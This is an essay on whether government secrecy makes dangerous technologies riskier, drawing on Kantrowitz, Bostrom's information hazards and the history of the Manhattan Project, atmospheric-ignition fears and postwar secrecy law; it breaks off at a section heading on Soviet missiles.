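# State secrecy, war footing and the risk from dangerous technologies

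## What secrecy is said to do to technological risk

Governments have developed several of the past century's most dangerous technologies in secret, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and tools for breaking into computers. They usually keep such work secret for defence, because an enemy who learns how a weapon works can copy it or prepare against it. Critics, many of them scientists who did secret work themselves, have argued that secrecy also does damage at home. They think a state organised for war, with secret institutions and a habit of urgency, is more likely to cause a disaster with such technologies. The same dispute now extends to artificial intelligence and parts of biology.

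The Danish physicist Niels Bohr recalled in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) that he knew nothing of the joint American and British project to build an atomic bomb until the autumn of 1943, when he escaped from occupied Denmark and came to England at the British government's invitation. Few people alive understood the physics better, but he had lacked permission to know about the project. Classification legally marks information so that only people whom a government has approved, or "cleared", may see it, and expertise does not count as approval. Even among cleared people, compartmentation divides the work so that each person knows only what the task needs. The security state consists of a country's military, intelligence and weapons institutions and the laws that let them work this way.

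War footing means running institutions as if at war, putting speed ahead of ordinary review. There was a war in 1943, but institutions can also be run this way in peacetime. Governments have historically interpreted "national security" narrowly in peacetime and more broadly in wartime, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American rules. In February 2001, months before the attacks of that September, President George W. Bush described national security as including American prosperity in the world economy, a description the study objects to.

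### Five claims that cases can test

People who say that secrecy makes technology more dangerous are usually making several claims at once. Separating these claims helps because a single case may support one and count against another.

One argument is that urgency weakens safety review. Tests and outside checks take time, and an institution that believes a rival is close behind will want to skip them. A public race can be just as hasty, but urgency and secrecy tend to occur together. Bohr recalled that the fear of falling behind gave various countries a strong incentive to explore the military uses of atomic energy, and to do so in secret.

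Secrecy also keeps out experts who would catch errors. The Defense Science Board (1970), a body of scientific advisers to the Pentagon, warned that classifying technical information can easily do more harm than good by stifling criticism and review. Its example was the American lead in microwave electronics and computing, which grew after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research in those fields. This example is evidence about the speed of progress rather than safety. Showing that secrecy made something less safe would require a case where an outsider knew, or would have seen, what the insiders missed.

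A third complaint is that officials can use secrecy to hide harm and failure. In 1979 the writer James Bamford obtained 250 pages of government documents, some of them about a Justice Department inquiry into reported illegal spying by American intelligence agencies. According to *The Secrecy Charade*, an article published in Reason at the time, the Reagan administration classified the information again about two years later and demanded the pages back, although Bamford had already given some to a reporter for a London newspaper. The demand seems to have had little to do with thwarting a foreign enemy.

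A government that cannot see what a rival is building may assume the worst and build faster. Bohr called the result "a competition prepared in secrecy". A state's own secrecy can also distort its view of the rival. Steven Aftergood's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, examines Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's argument that secrecy had kept the American government from assessing the Soviet Union accurately. Some evidence comes from a period when Soviet secrecy lifted. Between 1986 and 1989 Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, helped open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), credits this with easing the end of the nuclear arms race. Much else was changing in Moscow in those years, so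 it is difficult to say how much the openness contributed.

The last claim is that secret stockpiles and findings leak, and the people exposed get no warning. The Defense Science Board guessed that a tightly controlled secret lasts perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. If that is roughly right, a state that makes or discovers something dangerous should expect others to have it before long, and keeping it secret until then stops everyone else from preparing.

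### Kantrowitz and the weapon of openness

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote the best-known short statement of the case against lasting secrecy, had worked on weapons himself. In the 1950s, his experiments with violent bursts of hot gas showed how to keep a missile's warhead from burning up as it fell back through the atmosphere. The laboratory he founded later built very large lasers, which became part of the basis for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's planned shield against missiles. Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* describes this work.

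"The Weapon of Openness" (Kantrowitz 1989) begins from Bohr's remark that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship, but "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". American defence scientists had known the idea for years, and a member of the Defense Science Board's task force had quoted a similar opinion that Bohr gave soon after the war. During the war, Bohr had urged openness on Roosevelt and Churchill without success. He wrote in his open letter that only "full mutual openness" could guarantee common security, whereas Kantrowitz thought the United States would gain from openness even if the Soviet Union gave nothing in return.

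He limited his argument to military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information that public decisions require, and he did not object to hiding the positions of submarines. He granted that publication helps the enemy, but asked whether it helps the home side more.

Kantrowitz based this view on the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as trial and the elimination of error. Secrecy hampers both. A new idea usually has to win support outside a hierarchy before the people at the top will listen, and secrecy makes that support much harder to find. Kantrowitz also distinguished "ordinary" errors, which anyone can correct because nobody important loses by it, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of money, prestige or politics. Removing a cherished error takes a fight. In open science, this fight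 takes place in journals and meetings, but in a secret project it almost always becomes a political battle that the stronger party wins, even though both sides use scientific jargon. Secrecy does more damage to more ambitious projects, because a small step beyond known machinery can follow a plan, while a large one depends on finding out what is wrong with the plan.

His example was SDI, a missile shield that would fail if an attacker could launch decoys that the defence could not tell from real warheads. The government classified the work on such countermeasures, so the public debate shrank to rival authorities giving conflicting interpretations of evidence that nobody else could inspect.

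Kantrowitz also held that secrecy corrupts, and that the corruption grows. Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz read the list as a guide to what people use secrecy for. He argued that colleagues who see an abuse succeed and go unpunished copy it, and that as the abuse becomes normal, enforcement gets harder and the habit spreads faster.

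All this takes time, which is how Kantrowitz explained the success of secret science in the Second World War. People who join a new organisation in an emergency bring their standards with them, and they may not tolerate a colleague who uses secrecy to get ahead. Secrecy can therefore work well for a short time. Kantrowitz was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system. The danger is that people remember the early success and make secrecy permanent.

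Kantrowitz proposed a mild remedy in which governments would leave their classified programmes alone and pay for cheap academic research on the underlying science, "uncoupled" from the secret work. His precedent was cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had objected to open research in the field because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz saw the same possibility as a reason for open research, since if a few mathematicians without access to secrets could find what foreign agencies had missed, they could presumably find what the NSA had missed too.

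This is the best argument in the essay, but it supports only part of the thesis. It gives a reason to want open research alongside secret research, without showing that secret institutions decay. Kantrowitz offered hardly any cases of such decay, and he knew it. He told Reason magazine that he would like to learn the history of secrecy "so I could better make the case for openness".

### Does the decay happen?

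Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, accepts that secrecy does harm, including worse judgement and more corruption, but doubts that these harms grow over time. If secret agencies inevitably decayed, each would eventually do more harm than good, and governments would do well to close them or never start them. But a government can weigh a roughly constant harm against the benefits of secrecy, and may be right to accept it.

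Lewis points to organisations that have done secret technical work for decades, such as the NSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the large defence contractors. A quick comparison of their work in the 1950s and the 1980s does not suggest a dramatic decline. The NSA probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. Lewis concedes that the comparison is murky, since bigger budgets could have hidden a decline in the institutions, but he puts the burden of proof on those who claim there was one. That seems right, and Kantrowitz did not meet that burden.

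Will Bradshaw, who finds much of the essay persuasive, noticed another gap. It doesn't explain why many private companies do very well even though they also develop their products in secret, when secret government projects supposedly fail. He offered several guesses. Competitors quickly punish a firm that deceives itself. A firm's secret projects are probably shorter than a state's, and patents give it a reason to publish eventually. It can also show its work to an outside specialist under a confidentiality agreement, which is easier than getting someone a security clearance. The physicist Edward Teller, who worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the 1970 task force, made a related distinction in Reason. He thought it useless to keep secrets from the Soviet Union for longer than a year, but he granted that industry protects its know-how for long periods, which he thought nobody could do with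 a law of nature.

Both replies address whether secret organisations still make things that work, and bear much less on how much danger they create. An agency could produce excellent weapons for thirty years while concealing every injury its factories caused. A company soon hears from its customers when a product fails, but may hear much later when the product hurts somebody else. The five claims could still hold even if Kantrowitz is wrong about the decline of secret institutions.

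### The case for withholding

The opposing worry is that some knowledge does harm once it spreads. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, or in a bare idea. Showing that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in building one. Drawing attention to public facts can also be hazardous, because an attacker has a vast number of methods to choose from and anxious discussion points to the promising ones. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give the example of al-Qaeda, which was prompted to start a biological programme by American concern about bioterrorism.

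Withholding information can deny a rival a weapon, or at least delay it. How long the delay lasts depends on what the state withholds. The Defense Science Board thought classification was most useful for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, and essential for serious unrepaired weaknesses. It saw little to gain from classifying basic research, and judged that the amount of classified technical information could fall by perhaps 90 per cent. It also noted how quickly the Soviet Union had learned of the wartime nuclear work despite very strict secrecy.

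Bostrom considered how leaks affect whether a weapon should be invented at all, a question neither camp usually raises. A country that invents a weapon may have to face it in war if enemy spies obtain the blueprints. If secrecy can keep a state no more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy, a leading state that invents faster does not extend its lead and only hurries both sides towards more destructive arms. The safest course may then be to delay the research itself for as long as possible, rather than restrict who can read the results.

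Selective disclosure is an option between publication and secrecy. Lewis and colleagues recommend releasing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, and the best way depends on who the bad actors are. A few sophisticated ones will probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it adds little risk and helps the defence. But a large number of unsophisticated ones may need exactly the step that a paper would describe.

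Two cases show how hard it is to decide whether to publish dangerous research. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary kind. Critics feared that someone would try the same with smallpox, a related virus, and said the paper should never have appeared. Others thought publication was useful because it showed that vaccine alone might not be enough and spurred work on drugs. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence because no remedy existed. This also limited the number of groups able to look for a remedy. When other laboratories received the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. No state had classified the work. The researchers had withheld the sequence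 themselves, apparently with good intentions, which made a false alarm harder to check.

With AI, openness can produce the urgency that critics blame on secrecy. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, the leaders will be close together. If a very advanced system needs six more months of work before its makers can control it, only a developer with a lead longer than that can do the work and stay in first place. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much slower than an unsafe one.

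Yet Bostrom also saw a reason to let outsiders in. Developers get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe, so an optimistic team will deceive itself more easily about safety, and outside experts should help most there. He concluded that the effect of openness depends on what is shared. He thought sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, and openness about a project's goals and governance was generally welcome. Openness about science and code could be dangerous late in a race. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also spur competitors on. The leading AI companies still published much of their research when Bostrom was writing. They have since become more closed, which makes it more pressing to decide what they and governments should share.

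### What to ask of each case

Neither side's list of considerations establishes how much weight each consideration deserves, as Bostrom acknowledges of his own catalogue of hazards. The weight has to come from history, and it helps to ask what the state hid, from whom, what harm followed, and what disclosure would have changed.

The Defense Science Board suspected that classification sometimes works better against friends than against potential enemies. Teller recalled American security officers trying to stop a Soviet visitor from telling uncleared Americans about a Soviet advance that secret American laboratories, like the Soviet Union, already knew about.

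The known cases are a poor sample of secrecy's effects. Leaks and inquiries reveal failures, but cases where secrecy kept a weapon from an enemy may still be secret, as may some of the worst accidents. Harm that followed secrecy may instead have come from haste or from the technology itself, in which case it would have happened without secrecy too. Disclosure would have helped only if an outsider could have understood the information and acted on it in time, and that benefit has to be weighed against what a rival would have learned from the same information.

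## The Manhattan Project and the secrecy laws that followed it

Kantrowitz regarded the Second World War as the period when secret science worked, and the American atomic bomb is the obvious example. The army ran the Manhattan Project at full scale for about three years, from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge, to August 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the peak workforce at about 125,000, almost one in every thousand people in the country. Turnover was high, so perhaps half a million people worked on the project at some point, most of them without knowing what they were making.

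### How Groves hid the project

Groves spread the work across the country. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, others at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. Compartmentation was strict at the factories. Young women at Oak Ridge turned knobs to keep a needle within a set range, and many learned the purpose of their machines only from the news about Hiroshima.

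Secrecy was looser at Los Alamos, where the director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings at which scientists from different groups discussed each other's problems, although Groves disliked the practice. When Oppenheimer issued the laboratory's first formal secrecy rules in November 1943, he promised that they would interfere with the work as little as possible, as Dyson recounts in *Secrecy versus Openness*.

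He had reason to worry about interference. In 1941 British scientists sent Washington the MAUD report, which concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable. Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. In two years of work, they had not considered a bomb driven by fast neutrons, the only kind of uranium bomb that works. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. This is a clear case of an outsider correcting an error that insiders had missed, although Briggs's poor management was at least as much to blame as secrecy. The error also delayed the bomb rather than making it more dangerous.

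The project had cost $1.83 billion by August 1945. That was only about nine days of American war spending, so the War Department could hide it in its budget. Congress voted the money with almost no idea what it was for. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few leaders of the House of Representatives about the project in February 1944 and a few senators that June. Harry Truman, then a senator leading a committee that investigated waste in war spending, began asking about the plants in 1943. Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman still knew very little when he became vice-president in January 1945. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Stimson and Groves gave the new president his first full briefing on 25 April, less than three months before the first test.

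Hiding the money may also have created a reason to use the bomb, because officials who have spent a fortune without asking have an unusually strong need to show results. In May 1945 Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had done most to interest the American government in atomic weapons, met James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb. Szilard's account is one man's recollection of a conversation that went badly for him, and it doesn't show why Truman used the bomb.

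### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller hoped to use a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to fuse light nuclei and set off a larger explosion. He noticed that the heat might also fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. The hydrogen in the oceans might also fuse.

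Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes Compton as the leading expert on how very hot air loses heat by radiation. Bethe thought the trip unnecessary. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Further work soon persuaded Teller too.

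The fullest surviving version of the argument is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

The argument compares the rate at which fusion heats a patch of air with the rate at which radiation cools it. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The report called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". The fire can sustain itself only if this ratio falls below one.

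Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the more pessimistic version of their calculation, any two nuclei that collided would react, whatever their speed. In the other, slow nuclei seldom reacted, because their electric charges push them apart. Both versions assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released by the most energetic of the likely reactions.

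Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), according to a passage that Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. Wiescher and Langanke note that real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is far wider. In a large fireball, the escaping X-rays would also collide with electrons and carry off more energy.

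The conclusion of LA-602 was less confident than its calculations. LA-602 concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it could not quite rule out some more complicated way of burning. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

No known wartime calculation gave a probability that the bomb would destroy the world. LA-602 compared rates of heating and cooling, and gave no odds. The popular story that the scientists knowingly accepted a small chance of destroying the world comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. She reported that he had decided to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million, though Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the article's figure as slightly less than one in three million.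 Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus adds that many of Compton's quotations in her article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. He later went further, insisting that it was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. Between the two statements, in the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any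 circumstances.

The wartime physicists were right, but Ord thinks they had not checked well enough. They worked under pressure on a weapon they wanted to succeed, and no outsider reviewed the result. The people checking the danger all belonged to one small circle. Konopinski, who worked on the problem with Teller, had earlier held a fellowship under Bethe, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023).

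Some physicists outside the project could have helped. One was George Gamow, who had worked out with Teller in 1938 how to calculate the rate of fusion in a hot gas, the method on which the estimate depended. Security officers kept him off the project because he had held the nominal rank of colonel in the Soviet army as a teacher at an army school.

Ord cites the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 as a warning about trusting such calculations. Los Alamos scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Ord says the forecast was five megatons, while a caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) gives six. Ord argues that nobody should have run the first atomic test unless the chance of a major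 error in the ignition calculation was below 1 per cent, and that Bravo makes such confidence hard to justify.

The comparison is partly fair. The Bravo team was trying to predict a yield, whereas the ignition team only had to show that gains could not exceed losses, and it could safely exaggerate the gains. But overlooking an important reaction could have ruined either calculation. LA-602 did leave one out, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. The omission happened not to matter for ignition, but by the 1960s testing had roughly doubled the amount of that carbon in the atmosphere.

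Publishing the problem in 1943 would have told Germany that the Americans expected a bomb to work. That objection no longer applied after the war, and Bethe (1946) discussed the danger to air and water in a public article months before LA-602. Groves could have got some of the benefit of publication earlier, and in secret, by having a few physicists spend time challenging the work. Ord suggests a second team to repeat it independently and a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against going ahead.

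### Dissent inside the project

Secrecy affected arguments about policy more than it affected the physics. When Roosevelt learned in 1941 that British scientists advised their government on how to use the atomic bomb, he instead gave control of American nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists were doing most of the serious thinking about what would happen after the war.

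Bohr was famous enough to get around the rule. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt to have the United States and Britain tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that they could try to agree on controls and avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic and encouraged him to approach Churchill, who dismissed the idea. Ord credits Bohr with persuading Roosevelt, which seems too generous. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note that rejected telling the world about the project. It also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

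Ord argues that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan had little downside because Soviet spies were already sending the secrets home. Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much Stalin knew, and no one can say whether he would have accepted controls in return for being told about the bomb. But because of secrecy, only a few people ever considered the proposal, and one of those who rejected it thought Bohr might be a security risk.

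By the summer of 1945 the Chicago scientists had a lighter workload, which gave them more time to worry. On 1 June a committee advising Truman concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton reported this to his laboratory, and a group under the physicist James Franck began drafting a reply, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The group had seven members, including Szilard, and finished in ten days. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the writing.

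The Manhattan Project Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) was mainly about secrecy. It argued that the bomb could not remain America's "secret weapon" for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. Without international control, a nuclear arms race was certain to follow as soon as the United States revealed that it had the weapon. Franck's committee therefore wanted to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground first. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, considered ways of demonstrating the bomb and reluctantly decided that none would make Japan surrender. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, within the few years the report had predicted.

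On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full, and to consider the risk of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord says that it went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The more usual account is that Szilard sent it through the project's chain of command, and that Groves held it until 1 August, when it went to Stimson's office and no further. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the army classified it. The text contained no technical secrets and the bomb was already public knowledge, so it looks much more like officials were avoiding embarrassment than protecting a weapon.

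It is less clear that openness would have changed the decision to bomb Hiroshima. A public debate in June 1945 would also have alerted Japan to the bomb. But officials could have let cleared scientists discuss policy from 1942 without revealing anything to an enemy, and the arguments would then have reached Washington while the bomb was still years from completion.

### What Germany missed and Stalin learned

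Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the military asked them to. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and gave his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, he asked his colleagues to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it reported that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Soon afterwards, the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

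Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor, and Louis Turner to hold back a paper suggesting a way to produce plutonium. German scientists also measured graphite, but wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and chose heavy water, which they could obtain only from a single plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a historian's judgement that Germany's programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American results.

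The Americans told the British that they had mismeasured graphite, but nobody told the Germans, who had also mismeasured it. Kantrowitz feared that secrecy would leave errors uncorrected, and in this case the uncorrected error was the enemy's.

The benefit may still have been small. Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. American scientists published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and Soviet scientists made no use of the paper for three years, until their spies drew attention to plutonium. Ord mentions both cases, which suggest that publication doesn't always inform a rival. Silence can sometimes reveal a secret too, as when Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb after the names of leading physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. The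 German bomb was in any case much further from completion than the Allies feared.

Secrecy failed badly against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a British official, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists first saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 and handed over detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist there, supplied details of its explosive lenses. The spies passed on about 10,000 typed pages in total, by one Soviet estimate. Ord reports that historians commonly credit them with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one or two years.

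Compartmentation could limit what Greenglass saw, but it could do little about Fuchs, whose job required him to understand the design. The spies mostly acted from conviction and often resented offers of money. Through its spies, Moscow knew about the British work more than three years before Truman received a full briefing on the American project. When Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that he had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise.

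Even a later attempt at careful disclosure went slightly wrong. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves wanted it to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version contained a sentence about a phenomenon that can shut down a reactor, and officials removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the sentence was important.

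### How the wartime rules became permanent

Most of the project's scientists expected secrecy to loosen once the war ended. Early in 1946 a group advising the State Department proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that separate national programmes, each more or less secret, would be a constant source of "fear, incitement and friction". The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, where it failed. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) concludes that such ambitious schemes can win wide support, though the support may be tenuous and cynical.

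Congress was drafting a domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act, at the same time. An early version had a section called "Dissemination of Information". In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the police soon arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed on uranium samples. Congress took this failure of wartime secrecy as a reason for more secrecy. It made the section much stricter and renamed it "Control of Information".

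Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, a victory for the scientists. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel for power. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but everything in this category was secret until the Commission decided to release it. The definition made no exception for information that somebody worked out alone from public books. People later called restricted data "born secret". The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death.

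Britain was one of the first countries shut out, even though its scientists had told the Americans about fast neutrons and then joined them at Los Alamos. The British built their own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) traces how the physicists' voluntary silence became this permanent system. His history supports Kantrowitz's fear about wartime secrecy, though the Soviet threat gave Congress a serious reason to keep it. A revised Act in 1954 opened much of the work on nuclear power to private companies but kept the category of restricted data, which remains in American law. By 1981 Teller was complaining of "millions of classified technical documents" and thought the limits harmed the country far more than anyone else, according to Dyson.

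Mark and Scher, who see the Act as a possible model for controlling AI research, think it may have helped indirectly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there is no well-known report of a terrorist group owning one. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint by countries. The lack of terrorist weapons probably owes more to the difficulty of making bomb fuel than to any secrecy law. The Manhattan Project spent about 60 per cent of its money at Oak Ridge, mostly on separating uranium for bomb fuel.

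The government tried to enforce the "born secret" rule against the press in 1979, when the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article came out. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government can treat a private citizen's own deductions as secret.

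## Races against rivals who were not racing: the German bomb and the missile gap

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. Outsiders could not see what he was doing. Bohr thought secrecy between states would make each assume the worst and hurry. The Americans did this with Germany, and again fifteen years later with Soviet missiles, although both rivals had decided against the crash programmes the Americans feared.

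### The German decision of 1942

In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had seen no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. The assumption was reasonable, and it also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

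That same month, German leaders decided against a full bomb programme. Their physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and building one would have taken materials and workers needed for other weapons. Heisenberg also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would leave the atmosphere intact. The Germans thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, and kept only a modest reactor project. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the decision more loosely, to the end of 1942.

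The Allies learned of this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere, because its agents could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily and saw no sign of the enormous factories a bomb would need. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he did not consider the matter settled while reports indicated that Germany had enough uranium. His investigators, the Alsos mission, followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize laboratories, papers and scientists. In November 1944 the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained doubtful until the following spring.

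Stimson's account to Congress changed during 1944. In February he told congressional leaders that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it had been in a serious race early on.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the file's reports of his conversations were invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why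 he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project because Germany had given up on building a bomb. The colleagues who stayed most often told him that they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used. Because Rotblat was ordered not to discuss his reasons for leaving, his colleagues avoided an argument they might have found uncomfortable, but many of them had the same information about Germany and stayed anyway.

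Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risk, has compared Szilard's experience with that of Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who feared Soviet missiles in the 1950s, to warn AI researchers. He argues that without the scientists' fear of Germany the United States would probably not have rushed, and that the rush may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. A delay of that length would have put the first bomb after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control might have had a better chance. A decade seems too long, because the Americans had other reasons to want a bomb. The MAUD report had persuaded them that one was practicable, and they were at war with Japan from December 1941.

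American secrecy may also have prevented a real race. Its main purpose was to keep the Germans from learning about the project, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*. He cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence of what the Germans knew. But German leaders who believed that nobody could finish a bomb in time would have had good reason to reconsider if they had learned about Oak Ridge, and they might then have started the programme that the Americans feared. More openness in Germany, by contrast, would have reassured the Americans.

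### Four Soviet missiles

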